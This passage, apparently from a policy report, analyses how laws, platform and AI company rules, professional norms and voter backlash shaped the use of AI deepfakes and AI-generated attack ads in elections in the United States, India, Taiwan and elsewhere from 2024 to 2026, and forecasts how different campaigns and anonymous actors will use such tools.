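The "no overall link" result is similarly imprecise. On the same scale, its interval of −0.059 to 0.023 is consistent with laws nearly eliminating AI content and with laws increasing it. A second analysis in the same study compared candidates across states and found slightly more AI content where a law applied, by about 6% for notice laws and 15% for bans. The ban figure comes from only two states, Texas and Minnesota. It is more likely that states with more AI in their politics legislated sooner, or that these two states differ from the rest, than that banning deepfakes encourages AI use.

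The laws are also hard to date. The study lists California as regulating from January 2024, but the state already had a deepfake law from 2019, which the legislature extended to 2027. The 2024 law was blocked weeks before the election that the study measures.

A larger problem is that most of the laws target deceptive depictions of candidates, while the test counts all detectable AI except in video, which it leaves out. Even a paragraph about road repairs that a candidate wrote with a chatbot counts. A law could therefore stop every forged video of an opponent without changing the score. The study is good evidence that the laws have not made campaigns noticeably wary of AI in general, but it offers almost no evidence about AI attacks.

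The near-total lack of AI notices described earlier is more useful evidence. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not judge whether particular candidates had broken a law, since that would have meant deciding what counted as deceptive. But if notice laws had created a general habit of disclosure, some of the X posts in the study should have carried notices.

### Prison terms and defamation cases abroad

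Taiwan made it a crime, punishable with prison, to distribute deepfakes of candidates. News coverage kept the danger in people's minds after police arrested a YouTuber in 2021 for selling pornographic deepfakes of politicians and other public figures. Daepp and colleagues think this probably deterred Taiwanese campaigns and influencers in 2024, but this is partly a guess because they did not interview content makers there.

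In India, a social media influencer said that an arrest had made him more careful about the accuracy of his posts. The founder of a marketing firm listed fear of legal retribution among his main reasons for limiting what he posted with AI. Several founders of AI companies said they turned down "unethical" requests because of legal worries. Their concern was defamation, which does not depend on any AI-specific law. Several well-publicised cases at the start of the election season made it seem more pressing.

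American campaigns have much less to fear from libel suits than Indian ones. A politician who sues for libel in the United States must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, and courts are especially protective of parody. Indian creators responded to the risk partly by making their use of AI obvious, with cartoonish pictures or a watermark. Doing the same would protect Americans under most state laws, but they would be reasonably safe from a libel suit without it.

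Fear of prosecution does harm that these interviews don't measure. It deters people who can be identified, and it doesn't distinguish well between a forged confession and a sharp but fair joke about a minister. It also gives officials who can threaten critics with arrest an advantage over those who can't. The interviews show that Indian creators held back, but some of what they withheld may have been legitimate criticism.

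The threat of punishment also applies only within a country's borders, so Taiwan's prison terms could make attacks by Taiwanese campaigns rarer without affecting the foreign operations described earlier.

### Platforms and AI companies

Advertising platforms can enforce their own rules without a court. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires political advertisers to declare when they have digitally created or altered realistic images, video or audio to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. It stores the declaration in its public ad archive. Google has a similar rule. Neither rule bans attack ads that use such material, provided the advertiser declares it.

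Advertisers make the declaration themselves, and there is no good count of how often they leave it out, partly because the platforms omit the label from their downloadable data. These advertising rules do not cover ordinary posts. Instagram automatically labels some images when certain editing tools have left a trace in the file, but the X posts that Gueorguieva and colleagues checked had no such labels.

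A second California law in 2024 would have required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. The judge in the parody case struck it down as well, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

The companies that make AI tools have stricter rules on paper. OpenAI reported that in the month before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and their running mates. This is one of the few figures in this field that count actual refusals. It doesn't show why users wanted the pictures or how many then went to another image generator.

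ElevenLabs said it had deactivated the account used to make the Biden audio, the Colorado broadcaster KRDO reported, but the calls had already gone out. Having an account and making a small payment had not deterred Carpenter either, perhaps because he did not think he was doing anything wrong. He described the job as "another gig" and assumed that Kramer worked for Biden.

In India, the small monthly fee mentioned earlier seemed to have more effect, possibly because it tied ElevenLabs' users to identified payment accounts. If so, traceability would have strengthened the fear of legal action, since people have little reason to fear defamation charges if nobody can find them. However, nobody has measured the drop in use, and the evidence for it is what fact-checkers noticed in the material that reached them.

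Company limits also apply only inside the company's own products, so they restrain casual users much more than a party whose technical team can run an open model on its own machines. During a border conflict involving India in 2025, any blood in the AI images that ordinary users shared was cartoonish, presumably because popular image generators refuse realistic gore.

Daepp and colleagues suggest making visible watermarks the default. Any watermark can be removed with some effort, but they think many creators would leave it in place and that removing it would show an intention to deceive. Such evidence could matter in a state like Texas, where proving intent is the hard part of a case.

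### Professional pledges

In May 2023 the board of the American Association of Political Consultants condemned deceptive deepfakes in political advertising and said that using them would violate the association's code of ethics. A trade association can discipline or expel only its own members.

Within weeks of the norm's introduction, the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, then governor of Florida, posted apparently AI-made pictures of Trump hugging and kissing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. Stewart and Littau report that the campaign mixed them with real photographs and added no notice. Staff justified this by pointing out that Trump's side had been posting fake images of its own. Voluntary rules commonly have this weakness, because each campaign can call its own breach a reply to somebody else's.

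Most voters also disapproved of the ads, according to the 2026 survey by the association's foundation, but some consultants made them anyway. Their professional body's statement had defined the offence as deception, so a consultant who labels or exaggerates an ad can say that it deceives nobody. The statement may have discouraged hidden forgery without discouraging attacks, but nobody has compared members with non-members to find out.

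Divyendra Singh Jadoun and the other Indian technologists who published the pledge described earlier had more to lose. Promising to be open about using AI gave them a way to keep selling harmless services, such as cloned greetings, and set them apart from the makers of sexual and fraudulent fakes. The pledge coincided with the legal scare, so its separate effect is impossible to judge.

### Why the parties split in 2026

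Republicans paid for about four-fifths of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project found in the 2026 campaign, while Democrats mostly avoided them. In the 2024 experiment described earlier, each party's voters recognised AI deception as a breach of norms when their own side did it. So the two parties' campaigns behaved differently even though their supporters apparently had similar standards.

The Democratic record fits a narrow objection to putting words in an opponent's mouth better than a general objection to AI in campaigning. A party with the general objection should have used less AI everywhere, but the gap between the parties' candidates in websites, emails and posts was only about 5%. There were also exceptions among Democrats, such as Jasmine Crockett's inflated crowd and the former Democratic governor Andrew Cuomo's ads about Zohran Mamdani.

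It also fits a good deal of Republican lawmaking. Texas passed the first ban, and Florida, Alabama, Mississippi, Idaho, Utah, Indiana and Montana adopted notice laws under Republican majorities. Legislators in those states evidently thought deceptive AI content was wrong or at least unpopular. It would be surprising for so many of the party's state politicians to write the norm into law if its campaigns had simply rejected it.

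Strategic motives are easier to see among Democrats. Talarico's boast that humans had made his ad is believable only from a candidate who isn't using AI attacks himself, so each Democrat who avoided such attacks could criticize an opponent who used them. Democrats also had less need to attack because they were having a good year. Candidates who are ahead generally attack less, with or without AI.

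The Republican strategy is harder to explain, since the ads drew complaints and the party lost ground. Defending the White House in a bad midterm gave the party reason to attack, and outside groups with large budgets were already paying for many of its ads. These conditions explain the attacks better than the use of AI to make them. They also don't explain why Republicans used AI against one another in primaries, as Ken Paxton and John Cornyn did when each released an AI video of the other.

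Imitation of party leaders helps explain those primaries. Trump was posting AI pictures of himself and his opponents well before most candidates did, without visibly losing support among Republican voters. Republican leaders' praise for the AI industry may also have made their voters more relaxed about such content. A candidate who copies Trump's style in a primary may be showing loyalty as much as criticising a rival. However, the DeSantis pictures attacked Trump, and DeSantis's staff described them as retaliation, so a grudge can also motivate copying.

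The evidence best supports a combination of explanations, in which Democrats avoided AI attacks because abstaining was useful and had few drawbacks, and Republicans used them because their leaders had made them normal. But the evidence consists of ads, quotations and timing, all of which are consistent with more than one explanation. Comparing candidates close to Trump with other Republicans in equally difficult races would separate imitation from electoral pressure. Democratic restraint will be easier to interpret once some Democratic candidates are trailing badly in races they could plausibly win.

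## Which deterrents shaped behaviour in 2024

In 2024 neither party's campaigns made much use of AI to attack the other, and forged videos of candidates were rare in most of the world. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 cases of deepfake election disinformation that year across the 50 countries with competitive national elections, or about four per country, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*.

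Private messaging could hide many more uses of AI. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a study of two million WhatsApp messages in India. Of the 1,858 that had gone viral, fewer than two dozen contained any AI content, friendly or hostile. The scarcity seems to have been real, but researchers disagree about what caused it.

### The rival explanations

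Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI gave people who wanted to deceive voters little they did not already have. They treat misinformation as a market in which people look for claims that match what they already believe, so a false story mostly reaches voters who agree with it. Those voters will accept a slowed-down speech or a clip from a video game, while the other side's supporters will reject even a polished forgery. Additional misinformation therefore competes for the same small audience.

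Kapoor and Narayanan expect better tools to change little. They point out that earlier warnings about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023 did not come true either. They think the argument applies best to close, polarised races where the main parties are equally good at reaching voters, because voters there already get all the misinformation they want.

Simon and Altay agree about demand, and add that AI content has to reach voters, which is hard during an election when they are already swamped with content, and then change their minds. They cite Kalla and Broockman's 2017 meta-analysis of 40 field experiments, which put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. Simon and Altay think party loyalty, social background and politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more in 2024 than AI did.

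Daepp and colleagues argue that the main limits on forgeries were the risk of prosecution or a ruined reputation for the maker and the low chance of success, rather than price, quality or distribution. They attribute the low chance of success to social context, meaning that a fake works only if it fits what people already find plausible and are already paying attention to. This would explain why deepfakes clustered in short periods when people were unsure what was going on, such as a border clash or the media blackout before a vote.

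In the Munich Security Conference's October 2024 analysis, Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler credit laws and company rules, including a pledge against deceptive AI that large technology firms signed at the conference that February. They also cite campaigners' caution about their reputations, most voters' firm preferences, and tools that were not yet good enough to tempt people away from familiar editing tricks. The conference has some stake in the pledge, though Carr and Köhler admit that early results were "somewhat piecemeal".

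American campaign professionals gave a narrower reason: they believed that voters would punish candidates who made deepfakes. Jackson and Harper interviewed 20 consultants, AI vendors and others for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, half of them before the 2024 election and half after (*Promise and Peril*, 2025). Harper said in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that the main restraint had been "self-imposed" because staff and consultants held this belief.

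In terms of the rule set out earlier, Kapoor, Narayanan, Simon and Altay argue that *d*, the gain from an attack, is small. The other explanations are that exposure is likely or damaging. The table shows what each explanation predicts. Some of these predictions are the researchers' own, and others follow from their arguments.

| Explanation | Who should hold back | Where forgeries should be rarest | What should happen as tools improve |
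|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand and cheap substitutes | Nobody in particular | Close, polarised races | Little change |
| Scarce attention and weak persuasion | Nobody in particular | Wherever voters already have plenty of information | Perhaps more content, but little more influence |
| Legal risk, reputation and social context | People who can be identified | Where arrests or lawsuits seem likely | Hidden forgeries stay rare, while open and flattering uses spread |
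| Laws, company rules, industry norms and poor tools | Campaigns and users of mainstream software | Where governments and companies regulate | Restraint weakens |
| Expected punishment by voters | Candidates and their staff | Where campaigns believe voters mind | No change until campaigns stop believing it |

### Campaigns and anonymous accounts

Simon and Altay have a good explanation of why AI had little influence in 2024, but it is a weaker explanation of why American campaigns used it so little. A shortage of attention can't explain their restraint, since they could put a video in front of millions of people by buying airtime. Weak persuasion can't explain it either. Simon and Altay report that the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, a good part of which was spent on the kind of advertising that their own evidence finds nearly useless. Campaigns that buy ordinary ads with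 so little effect would not reject AI ads for being equally ineffective.

Jackson and Harper found that most misuse of generative AI in 2024 did not come from campaigns, which is what explanations based on reputation and voters' reactions would predict. Something specific to campaigns must have held them back, and both reputation and the quality of the tools could explain this.

Those explanations fit anonymous accounts and foreign governments less well. These actors had little to lose, so if fear of exposure had been the only deterrent, they should have produced forgeries in bulk. They did use AI. In Taiwan, an operation based in China pushed hoaxes such as a "secret history" of the outgoing president, which others soon exposed. Microsoft called the operation the first confirmed case of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election. But US intelligence agencies said in September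 2024 that generative AI was speeding up foreign influence operations without revolutionising them. Much of what the Taiwanese interviewees described was reworded text, which doesn't require a convincing fake video.

The undeterred actors made few deepfakes of candidates even though they had the means. The most likely reason is that forgeries offered little benefit, perhaps because simple editing was enough or because a forgery that contradicts what people know about a politician is soon discredited. R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* suggests another reason. A candidate's campaign will naturally fight false claims about the candidate, but the government has to answer false claims about how officials run the election because they have no such opponent. If that is right, forgers should find vote counting a more attractive subject than candidates.

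Fear of exposure is a reasonable explanation for why campaigns held back from using generative AI to attack opponents in 2024, while low rewards are a better explanation for anonymous people. Neither explains both groups, because anonymous people have little reason to fear exposure, and campaigns had more reason than anyone to think that damaging an opponent was worth paying for.

### India, Taiwan and the United States

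Taiwan threatened forgers with prison, Indian creators feared defamation cases, and American campaigns faced rarely enforced state laws. Hostile deepfakes were not clearly more common in the United States, which suggests that punishment was not the main deterrent.

The available figures tend to support this. AI was involved in about 6% of the misleading items that the News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, collected in 2024. In India, it appeared in about 1% of viral WhatsApp messages. But the Indian figure is a share of all viral messages, not just misleading ones, so the gap could disappear if both countries were measured the same way.

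Elections in Europe give little support to the idea that law deterred AI disinformation. The Alan Turing Institute, quoted by Simon and Altay, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Both counts are tiny and the difference between them is not meaningful, although the EU's Digital Services Act, one of the laws that Carr and Köhler credit, doesn't apply in Britain.

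Poor tools probably deterred actors more in some countries than in others. Researchers in South Africa found only a handful of AI items, mostly crude videos that viewers could easily recognise as fake. India had skilled firms and a strong market for synthetic media, yet the technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told Daepp and colleagues that deepfakes were "being co-opted only for two purposes", voter outreach and memes. This narrow use looks more like a choice than a technical limit.

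Slovakia is the case people most often cite on the other side. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. The party then lost. The timing fits Daepp and colleagues' idea that forgers wait until there is no time to check. Simon and Altay cite researchers who argue that distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling explain both why the clip spread and why the party lost. Both explanations could easily be true, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

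In Argentina's 2023 election, both presidential campaigns used AI images to make their own candidate look strong and the other look weak or out of touch. The images were labelled or so clearly fabricated that few voters would have believed them. The tools available then were already good enough for openly artificial attacks, and neither campaign seemed to expect much punishment for them. American campaigns reached that point about three years later.

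### Why the restraint broke down in the United States

Campaigns and their allies in the United States spent far more on AI ads in 2026 than in 2024. Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, writes that most of the 2026 ads showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Over the same period, more states passed laws restricting AI in political ads. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), 26 states had such a law at the end of 2025, and more than 30 did by June 2026.

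AI-generated campaign ads multiplied in 2024 as states passed more laws on them, which is strong evidence that state law was not the main deterrent. The laws may still have had some effect. Legislators could have been reacting to the ads, most of the laws require only a notice, and no count would include the forged confessions that campaigns decided not to make.

The notices were often missing. Ads without one accounted for 78% of the spending on the Wesleyan Media Project's list in early September, although some ran in states that don't require one. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an ad from the Republican campaign for governor because it lacked a label, and that the Republican called it satire in reply. Scott Babwah Brennen, who ran the New York University experiment on AI notices,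 told Michigan Public (2026) that he was not sure laws specific to AI make much difference.

A better test would compare how often the same group uses AI in states with and without these laws. National groups such as the Senate Leadership Fund buy ads in both, using the same consultants and software, so this comparison would come much closer to isolating the laws' effect.

#### Better tools

Better tools explain part of the increase. AI saves the most money on elaborate staged scenes, and Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates covered only the deceptions that people made in 2024. Axios reported that Brad Raffensperger, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, used AI to show his primary opponents shooting wildly in the air and fighting with padded poles. An ad supporting Thomas Massie showed his challenger abandoning Trump in a foxhole.

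The 2026 ads go against the impression many readers took from Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, that AI would remain marginal in campaigns. But the ads don't refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that better tools would not make political misinformation more effective. They use "misinformation" for outright false information, which leaves out most caricatures, and nobody has shown that the ads won votes. Their account of demand even fits the ads quite well, because a video that flatters partisans' low opinion of the other side can appeal to them even if they don't believe it.

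But Democrats could buy the same software at the same price, and so could parties in other countries, where no comparable shift has turned up. Cheap video made these attacks possible, but its availability does not explain who made them.

#### Weaker norms

Norms are the deterrent most likely to have shaped behaviour in 2024, and the order of events supports this. Harper warned in late 2025 that campaigns were ceasing to believe that voters would punish deepfakes, and pointed to AI videos that Trump and the White House had been posting to mock protesters and opponents. Some people condemned those videos and others did not. That autumn John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent after she declined to debate him. Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted an AI ad that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes, then quickly deleted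 it, which suggests that some campaigns still worried about backlash in 2025.

Within months, the deterrent seemed to worry fewer advertisers. Of the first 33 AI ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list, 20 premiered after the beginning of April 2026, according to its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Some of that increase is seasonal, because many primaries heat up in spring.

Pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for only 11% of the ads by September, although Harper had described the erosion as bipartisan. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) was closer to this pattern in October 2025, forecasting that one side would do most of the AI campaigning and that Republicans looked ready to be that side. Tech Times' *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reported that Democrats were still counting on voters' distrust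 of AI to make fabricated attacks a liability.

#### Company rules

Company rules had limited reach even in 2024. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent prompts about the candidates to three prominent image generators every week for the last three months of the campaign. The three companies moderated in fundamentally different ways, so a user refused by one could try another.

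Campaigns could also get around a company's rules by switching providers. OpenAI suspended chatbots that imitated two presidential candidates, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., but Jackson and Harper report that Kennedy's returned on another company's model. Both bots were used to present the candidates, so the rule had interrupted self-presentation rather than attacks. Such rules poorly explain why professionals showed restraint, and Harper said in 2025 that companies had little political incentive to do more.

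### The deterrents compared

| Deterrent | Whom it could reach | Evidence that it worked in 2024 | Whether it held in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment by voters | Candidates, parties, consultants | Consultants named it in interviews, and campaigns made few AI attacks | Mostly for Democrats, much less for Republicans |
| US state laws on AI in elections | Named American sponsors | Very little, since hardly anyone enforced them | No, for open attacks. Unknown for hidden forgery |
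| Prison terms in Taiwan, defamation law in India | Residents whom police or courts can identify | Indian creators described changing their work. Nobody interviewed Taiwanese creators | Unknown |
| Company rules | Casual users of mainstream tools | OpenAI refused many requests, but users could switch | Too weak to stop realistic ads by professionals |
| Reputation for honest work | Consultants, influencers and AI firms that use their own names | Indian interviewees gave it as a reason | Weak in the US, unknown in India |
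| Quick rebuttal by rivals and fact-checkers | Anyone forging a candidate | Others soon exposed the fakes in Taiwan and New Hampshire | Did not stop attacks that nobody had to believe |
| Poor tools | Everyone | Cheapfakes greatly outnumbered AI fakes | No |
| Low rewards for deception | Everyone, including anonymous and foreign actors | Forgeries were rare even among actors with little to fear | Perhaps for hidden forgery, but not for open mockery |

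Of the deterrents listed, only rebuttals, poor tools and low rewards could have affected an anonymous account abroad, and none of them is a threat of punishment. Most of the deterrents that did threaten someone relied on the belief that a voter, client or prosecutor would react. Such a belief can change faster than a law, and can change even while the law stays the same.

### What people said and what they did

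The strongest statements about restraint come from people explaining their own good behaviour, which is a reason for caution. Even one set of interviews can support different accounts. Harper told Route Fifty that norms were the main restraint, while CDT (2025) credited companies' policies in the newsletter announcing the same report. The two accounts are compatible, but 20 interviews can't show whether norms or policies mattered more.

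The consultants' belief about voters also appears to have been partly wrong. In experiments by Jungherr and colleagues, parties faced almost no penalty when their candidates deceived people with AI. A mistaken belief can still deter people, but only until someone ignores it and faces little penalty, which may have happened between 2024 and 2026. If so, the professionals described their motives accurately in 2024, but their restraint was fragile because they overestimated the penalty.

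In a 2026 survey of campaign professionals, 59% said they were at least somewhat concerned about voter backlash to AI when asked about it directly, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*. But when asked for their top concerns, only 27% picked backlash, which came second to last, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and elections. Only 12% of those who used AI for content that voters see said they always disclosed it.

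The low rate of disclosure suggests that fear of backlash doesn't have to produce restraint. A campaign worried about how voters will react to AI can avoid it or use it without saying so. Because a disclosure notice lowers trust in the sponsor, keeping quiet is often easier. This kind of fear would push campaigns towards hidden use, roughly the opposite of what the Indian creators did when they feared a lawsuit. The Indian creators' accounts are also more convincing, because visible watermarks and deliberately cartoonish pictures support them.

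### What else changed between the elections

The American comparison is between a presidential election and a midterm in which Republicans were on the defensive. Republicans accounted for most of the growth in AI ads, so a change in their incentives could look like a general collapse of norms. The evidence can't rule out that Democrats would have made more of the ads if they had held the presidency and been losing ground.

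The 2026 list also covers only paid ads. No one has published a comparable count of hidden forgeries by anonymous accounts, so these may have been as rare in 2026 as in 2024, or much more common. The breakdown of restraint is therefore well documented only for sponsors who put their names on their ads, the people whom reputation and law were supposed to deter.

India and Taiwan have not yet held a second election to compare, as Taiwan is not due to elect another president until 2028 and India is not due to elect another parliament until 2029. Daepp and colleagues finished their interviews in June 2024, before the most convincing video tools arrived and before American campaigns had shown how little an open AI attack might hurt the campaign behind it. They predicted that social and technical limits together could largely keep hostile forgeries in check.

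## What mix of uses to expect as AI tools spread

In 2025, David Kanevsky, founder of the Republican firm 3D Strategic Research, told NOTUS that he did not expect AI to "show up in ways that voters see in their advertising" in the 2026 midterms. He expected consultants to use it in the background, to draft questionnaires, write code and analyse data. His prediction about ads was wrong within months. Interview research summarised by the Social Science Research Council gave a more accurate warning, that campaigns might be less restrained in the midterms than they had been in 2024.

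### What survived of the forecast that forgeries would stay rare

Daepp and colleagues expected identifiable people to rarely make hidden attacks, because they would fear prosecution or disgrace. They expected content with milder social consequences to become more common, including openly artificial portrayals and AIPasta, in which AI rewords one message into many.

Open mockery did become more common in the United States, so that part of the forecast holds up well. By Daepp and colleagues' definitions, a synthetic Josh Shapiro who says he is synthetic is a satirical attack, not a deepfake.

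The forecast did worse on realistic ads from sponsors with a reputation to protect. In October 2025 the NRSC made an AI video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying something he had told a reporter about the government shutdown ("every day gets better for us"). A small label in the corner disclosed the use of AI. Many people criticised the ad, and WBUR's *Inside the current and future use of AI in political ads* (2025) quotes the committee's reply that "AI is here and not going anywhere". Five months later the committee went further with its Talarico ad.

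Some of the 2026 ads are hard to place on either side. Shuham (2026), in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, describes one that a Republican super PAC released in April against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. In it, a very lifelike Brown lingers at the end of a birthday party, stabs at a half-eaten cake and pockets a noisemaker while the hosts wish he would leave. Few viewers would think this had happened, but nothing in the picture shows that it didn't. They have to recognise the scene as a joke, as they would if an actor had played Brown.

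Daepp and colleagues' reasoning that people weigh the social penalty for a fake against its chance of working still holds, but the assumption that the penalty would be high everywhere was wrong. American sponsors faced weaker laws than forgers in Taiwan and India, and American voters turned out to be fairly forgiving.

Legal risk may still affect the form and timing of American attacks. In Texas, the campaign of the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, posted a convincing fake video of his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, at a football game, cheering for a "soda tax, brisket tax, happiness tax". Goodwin filed a police report on 19 September under the state's 2019 deepfake law. Patrick's spokesman said the campaign's videos were parodies and that it had published none within 30 days of the election. Early voting began on 19 October, exactly 30 days after the report, so the case may depend partly on whether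 the 30 days are counted back from early voting or from election day. The videos seem to have disappeared from Patrick's X account, but nobody has established why.

### When realistic video costs almost nothing

AI probably cuts the cost of attacks more than the cost of self-promotion, because a campaign could always film its own candidate cheaply, while its opponent would never agree to act in a humiliating scene. This would shift the balance toward attacks, whereas equal savings would leave it unchanged. The table shows the effect for a small campaign, using invented numbers and counting points after any backlash.

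| | Promotional ad | Attack ad |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making it without AI | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of airing it | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Points gained | 1 | 1.5 |
| Points per $100,000 without AI | 2 | 1.5 |
| Points per $100,000 if making it is free | 2.5 | 3.75 |

Free AI video should move this campaign from promoting itself to attacking. A campaign that planned to spend $2 million airing the same attack would save only about 3%, so cheap video would hardly affect its choice. The shift towards attacks should therefore be strongest in small races and in unpaid posts, where making the video used to be nearly the whole cost.

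Generative AI saves a campaign more on promotion than on attacks when the campaign lacks footage of its own candidate, as with Imran Khan's speeches from jail or Modi's in languages he doesn't speak. This may partly explain why the best-known uses in India and Pakistan were promotional, while the best-known American ones were attacks.

Making video with AI still takes work, however. *AI Didn’t Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (Greenwood, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes a creative process with AI that is "labor intensive – achingly so". Someone still has to think of the joke, reject the bad versions and check that the result won't embarrass the client. Both kinds of ad require this work, and attacks may require more of it because lawyers are more likely to want to see them.

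Easily made fakes could also weaken attacks that use real footage. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that he worries less about people being duped than about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake. A politician has more reason to disown an embarrassing clip than a flattering one, so as fakes spread, genuine recordings of an opponent should lose some of their force. This slightly favours self-promotion. General distrust of AI could hurt any video that looks too polished, including self-promotional ones.

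### What each kind of actor is likely to do

These forecasts are judgements based on a few elections, and the observations in the last column could overturn them.

| Actor | What to expect | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Named American campaigns and allied groups, 2028 | More AI in promotional text, images and translation, and more attacks that carry a label or are plainly staged | Most of their AI ads turn out to be promotional, or they regularly pass off invented confessions as real footage |
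| Democrats, 2028 | Some trailing candidates start using AI attacks | Democrats avoid them even in close races where they are behind |
| Local candidates, 2027–2028 | AI text in most races, and fake videos of opponents in a few | A sample of contested races finds such videos in more than about one in ten |
| Anonymous and foreign accounts | More rewording, more languages and more video, but few forged candidates | The networks that platforms expose still post identical text, or rely mainly on forged candidates |
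| Indian parties, 2029 | Realistic hostile fakes stay rare under a party's own name | Parties routinely post them |

#### Named campaigns

For named campaigns, we can predict promotional uses of AI more confidently than attacks. In the data of Gueorguieva and colleagues, AI content on candidates' own channels, much of it self-presentation, was already increasing. It should keep increasing even if every campaign decides against AI attacks.

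Some campaigns will attack others and promote themselves in the same video. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes an ad in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, fights Trump in a boxing ring while the narrator praises Gottheimer's record of fighting for people. The ad makes Gottheimer look strong by showing him hit Trump, who was not running against him. Anyone who codes the tone of AI ads will need a category for ads like this, or the counts will depend on whether the coder finds the attack or the self-promotion more important.

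The forecast that attacks will carry labels is less certain than the forecast that they will look staged. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the many unlabeled ads to the patchwork of state laws. Sponsors have good reason to keep omitting labels where they can, because labels reduce trust in the sponsor.

Democrats are the most interesting test because they have avoided these ads for reasons that could be moral or tactical. A few days after the synthetic video of Jon Ossoff talking about farms, his campaign answered "yes" when a newspaper asked if it would commit to not using deepfakes that fabricate opponents' words or actions "to mislead voters", according to The Express Tribune (2026). That promise would still allow an obvious parody. Michael Franz told Shuham that the birthday party ad made him think Democrats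 may eventually find such videos too compelling to ignore. If Democrats who are losing still refuse to run them in 2028, their restraint will look much more like a norm than a tactic.

#### Local candidates

Local candidates have started copying the national style, but there is little sign that it works. In autumn 2025, three Republican-endorsed men running for a school board near Columbus, Ohio, released AI clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. The men lost, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. People disagreed about whether the clips were dangerous or harmless fun.

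The cost example suggests that small campaigns should move furthest towards attacks, but they also have strong reasons not to. Few voters know the candidates for a school board or state legislature, so these candidates benefit a lot from introducing themselves. They may also have to keep living in the same community as an opponent they attacked with a fake video.

Measurements of text and images don't suggest that local campaigns are ahead in using generative AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite earlier research in which local consultants and candidates seemed more likely to use it than national campaigns. But in their own data, congressional candidates scored about 16% higher for AI content than state legislative candidates, and mayoral candidates' scores did not rise significantly from 2024 to 2025. These measurements don't cover video, where a local surge would be most visible.

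Candidates who blame deepfakes for their losses may unintentionally encourage others to use them. A mayoral candidate in Louisiana said a deepfake ad was one reason for his defeat, a case Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite. Losing candidates tend to blame something other than themselves, but a consultant reading that story might conclude that deepfakes win elections.

#### Anonymous and foreign accounts

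Operators of anonymous accounts have good reason to keep using AI to reword their posts. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment by Dash and colleagues (2025), in which readers were significantly more likely to take AI-reworded posts as a sign of real social consensus than copied and pasted ones. Rewording helps with praise as much as with abuse, so the tone of the posts will depend mostly on who is paying. Foreign governments and hired networks have little backlash to fear, so they probably lean towards attacks, but a party that wants to look popular can buy fake enthusiasm from the same suppliers.

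More of this content will probably be video. Taiwanese organisations were already seeing content farms expand from text into video in 2024, and most video platforms have no reverse search that would let fact-checkers trace a clip to its source. Most fact-checkers still publish written articles, which people who get their news from short videos may never see.

The forecast for these accounts will be the hardest to check, because better concealment means fewer can be counted. If few are found during an election, the operators may have given up or may have avoided detection. The networks that platforms expose are a biased sample because clumsy operators are more likely to be caught. They are still useful, because even clumsy operators should switch to rewording if it is as cheap and effective as it seems, and the switch should show up in the exposed networks.

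### Tailoring the tone to the audience

AI can also change the mix by letting a campaign show attacks to one audience and promote itself to another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the voters lean towards the candidate and half are undecided. An attack gains 3 points among the leaners and loses 3 among the undecided, who dislike it, while promotion gains 2 points in each group. If everyone sees the same ad, promotion gains 2 points on average and the attack gains none. If the campaign can send the attack only to the leaners and the promotional ad only to the undecided, it gains 2.5 points on average. Half of its messages are then attacks, but the undecided voters think it is running a positive campaign.

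Promotion gains less from this because it has hardly any backlash to avoid. The undecided voters' dislike of the attack is also consistent with the results of the British leaflet experiment.

Creators in India already use AI to tailor stock-footage videos to viewers' caste and occupation, a practice Daepp and colleagues call "precision propaganda". American Republicans have begun to use AI to decide what to say to whom. Axios reported in April 2026 that their strategists were simulating voters' attitudes to events such as the Iran war and scanning social media for changes in opinion. One operative expected AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them to support Republican candidates. Democratic operatives were much slower to adopt these tools, partly because they worried about privacy and their own jobs.

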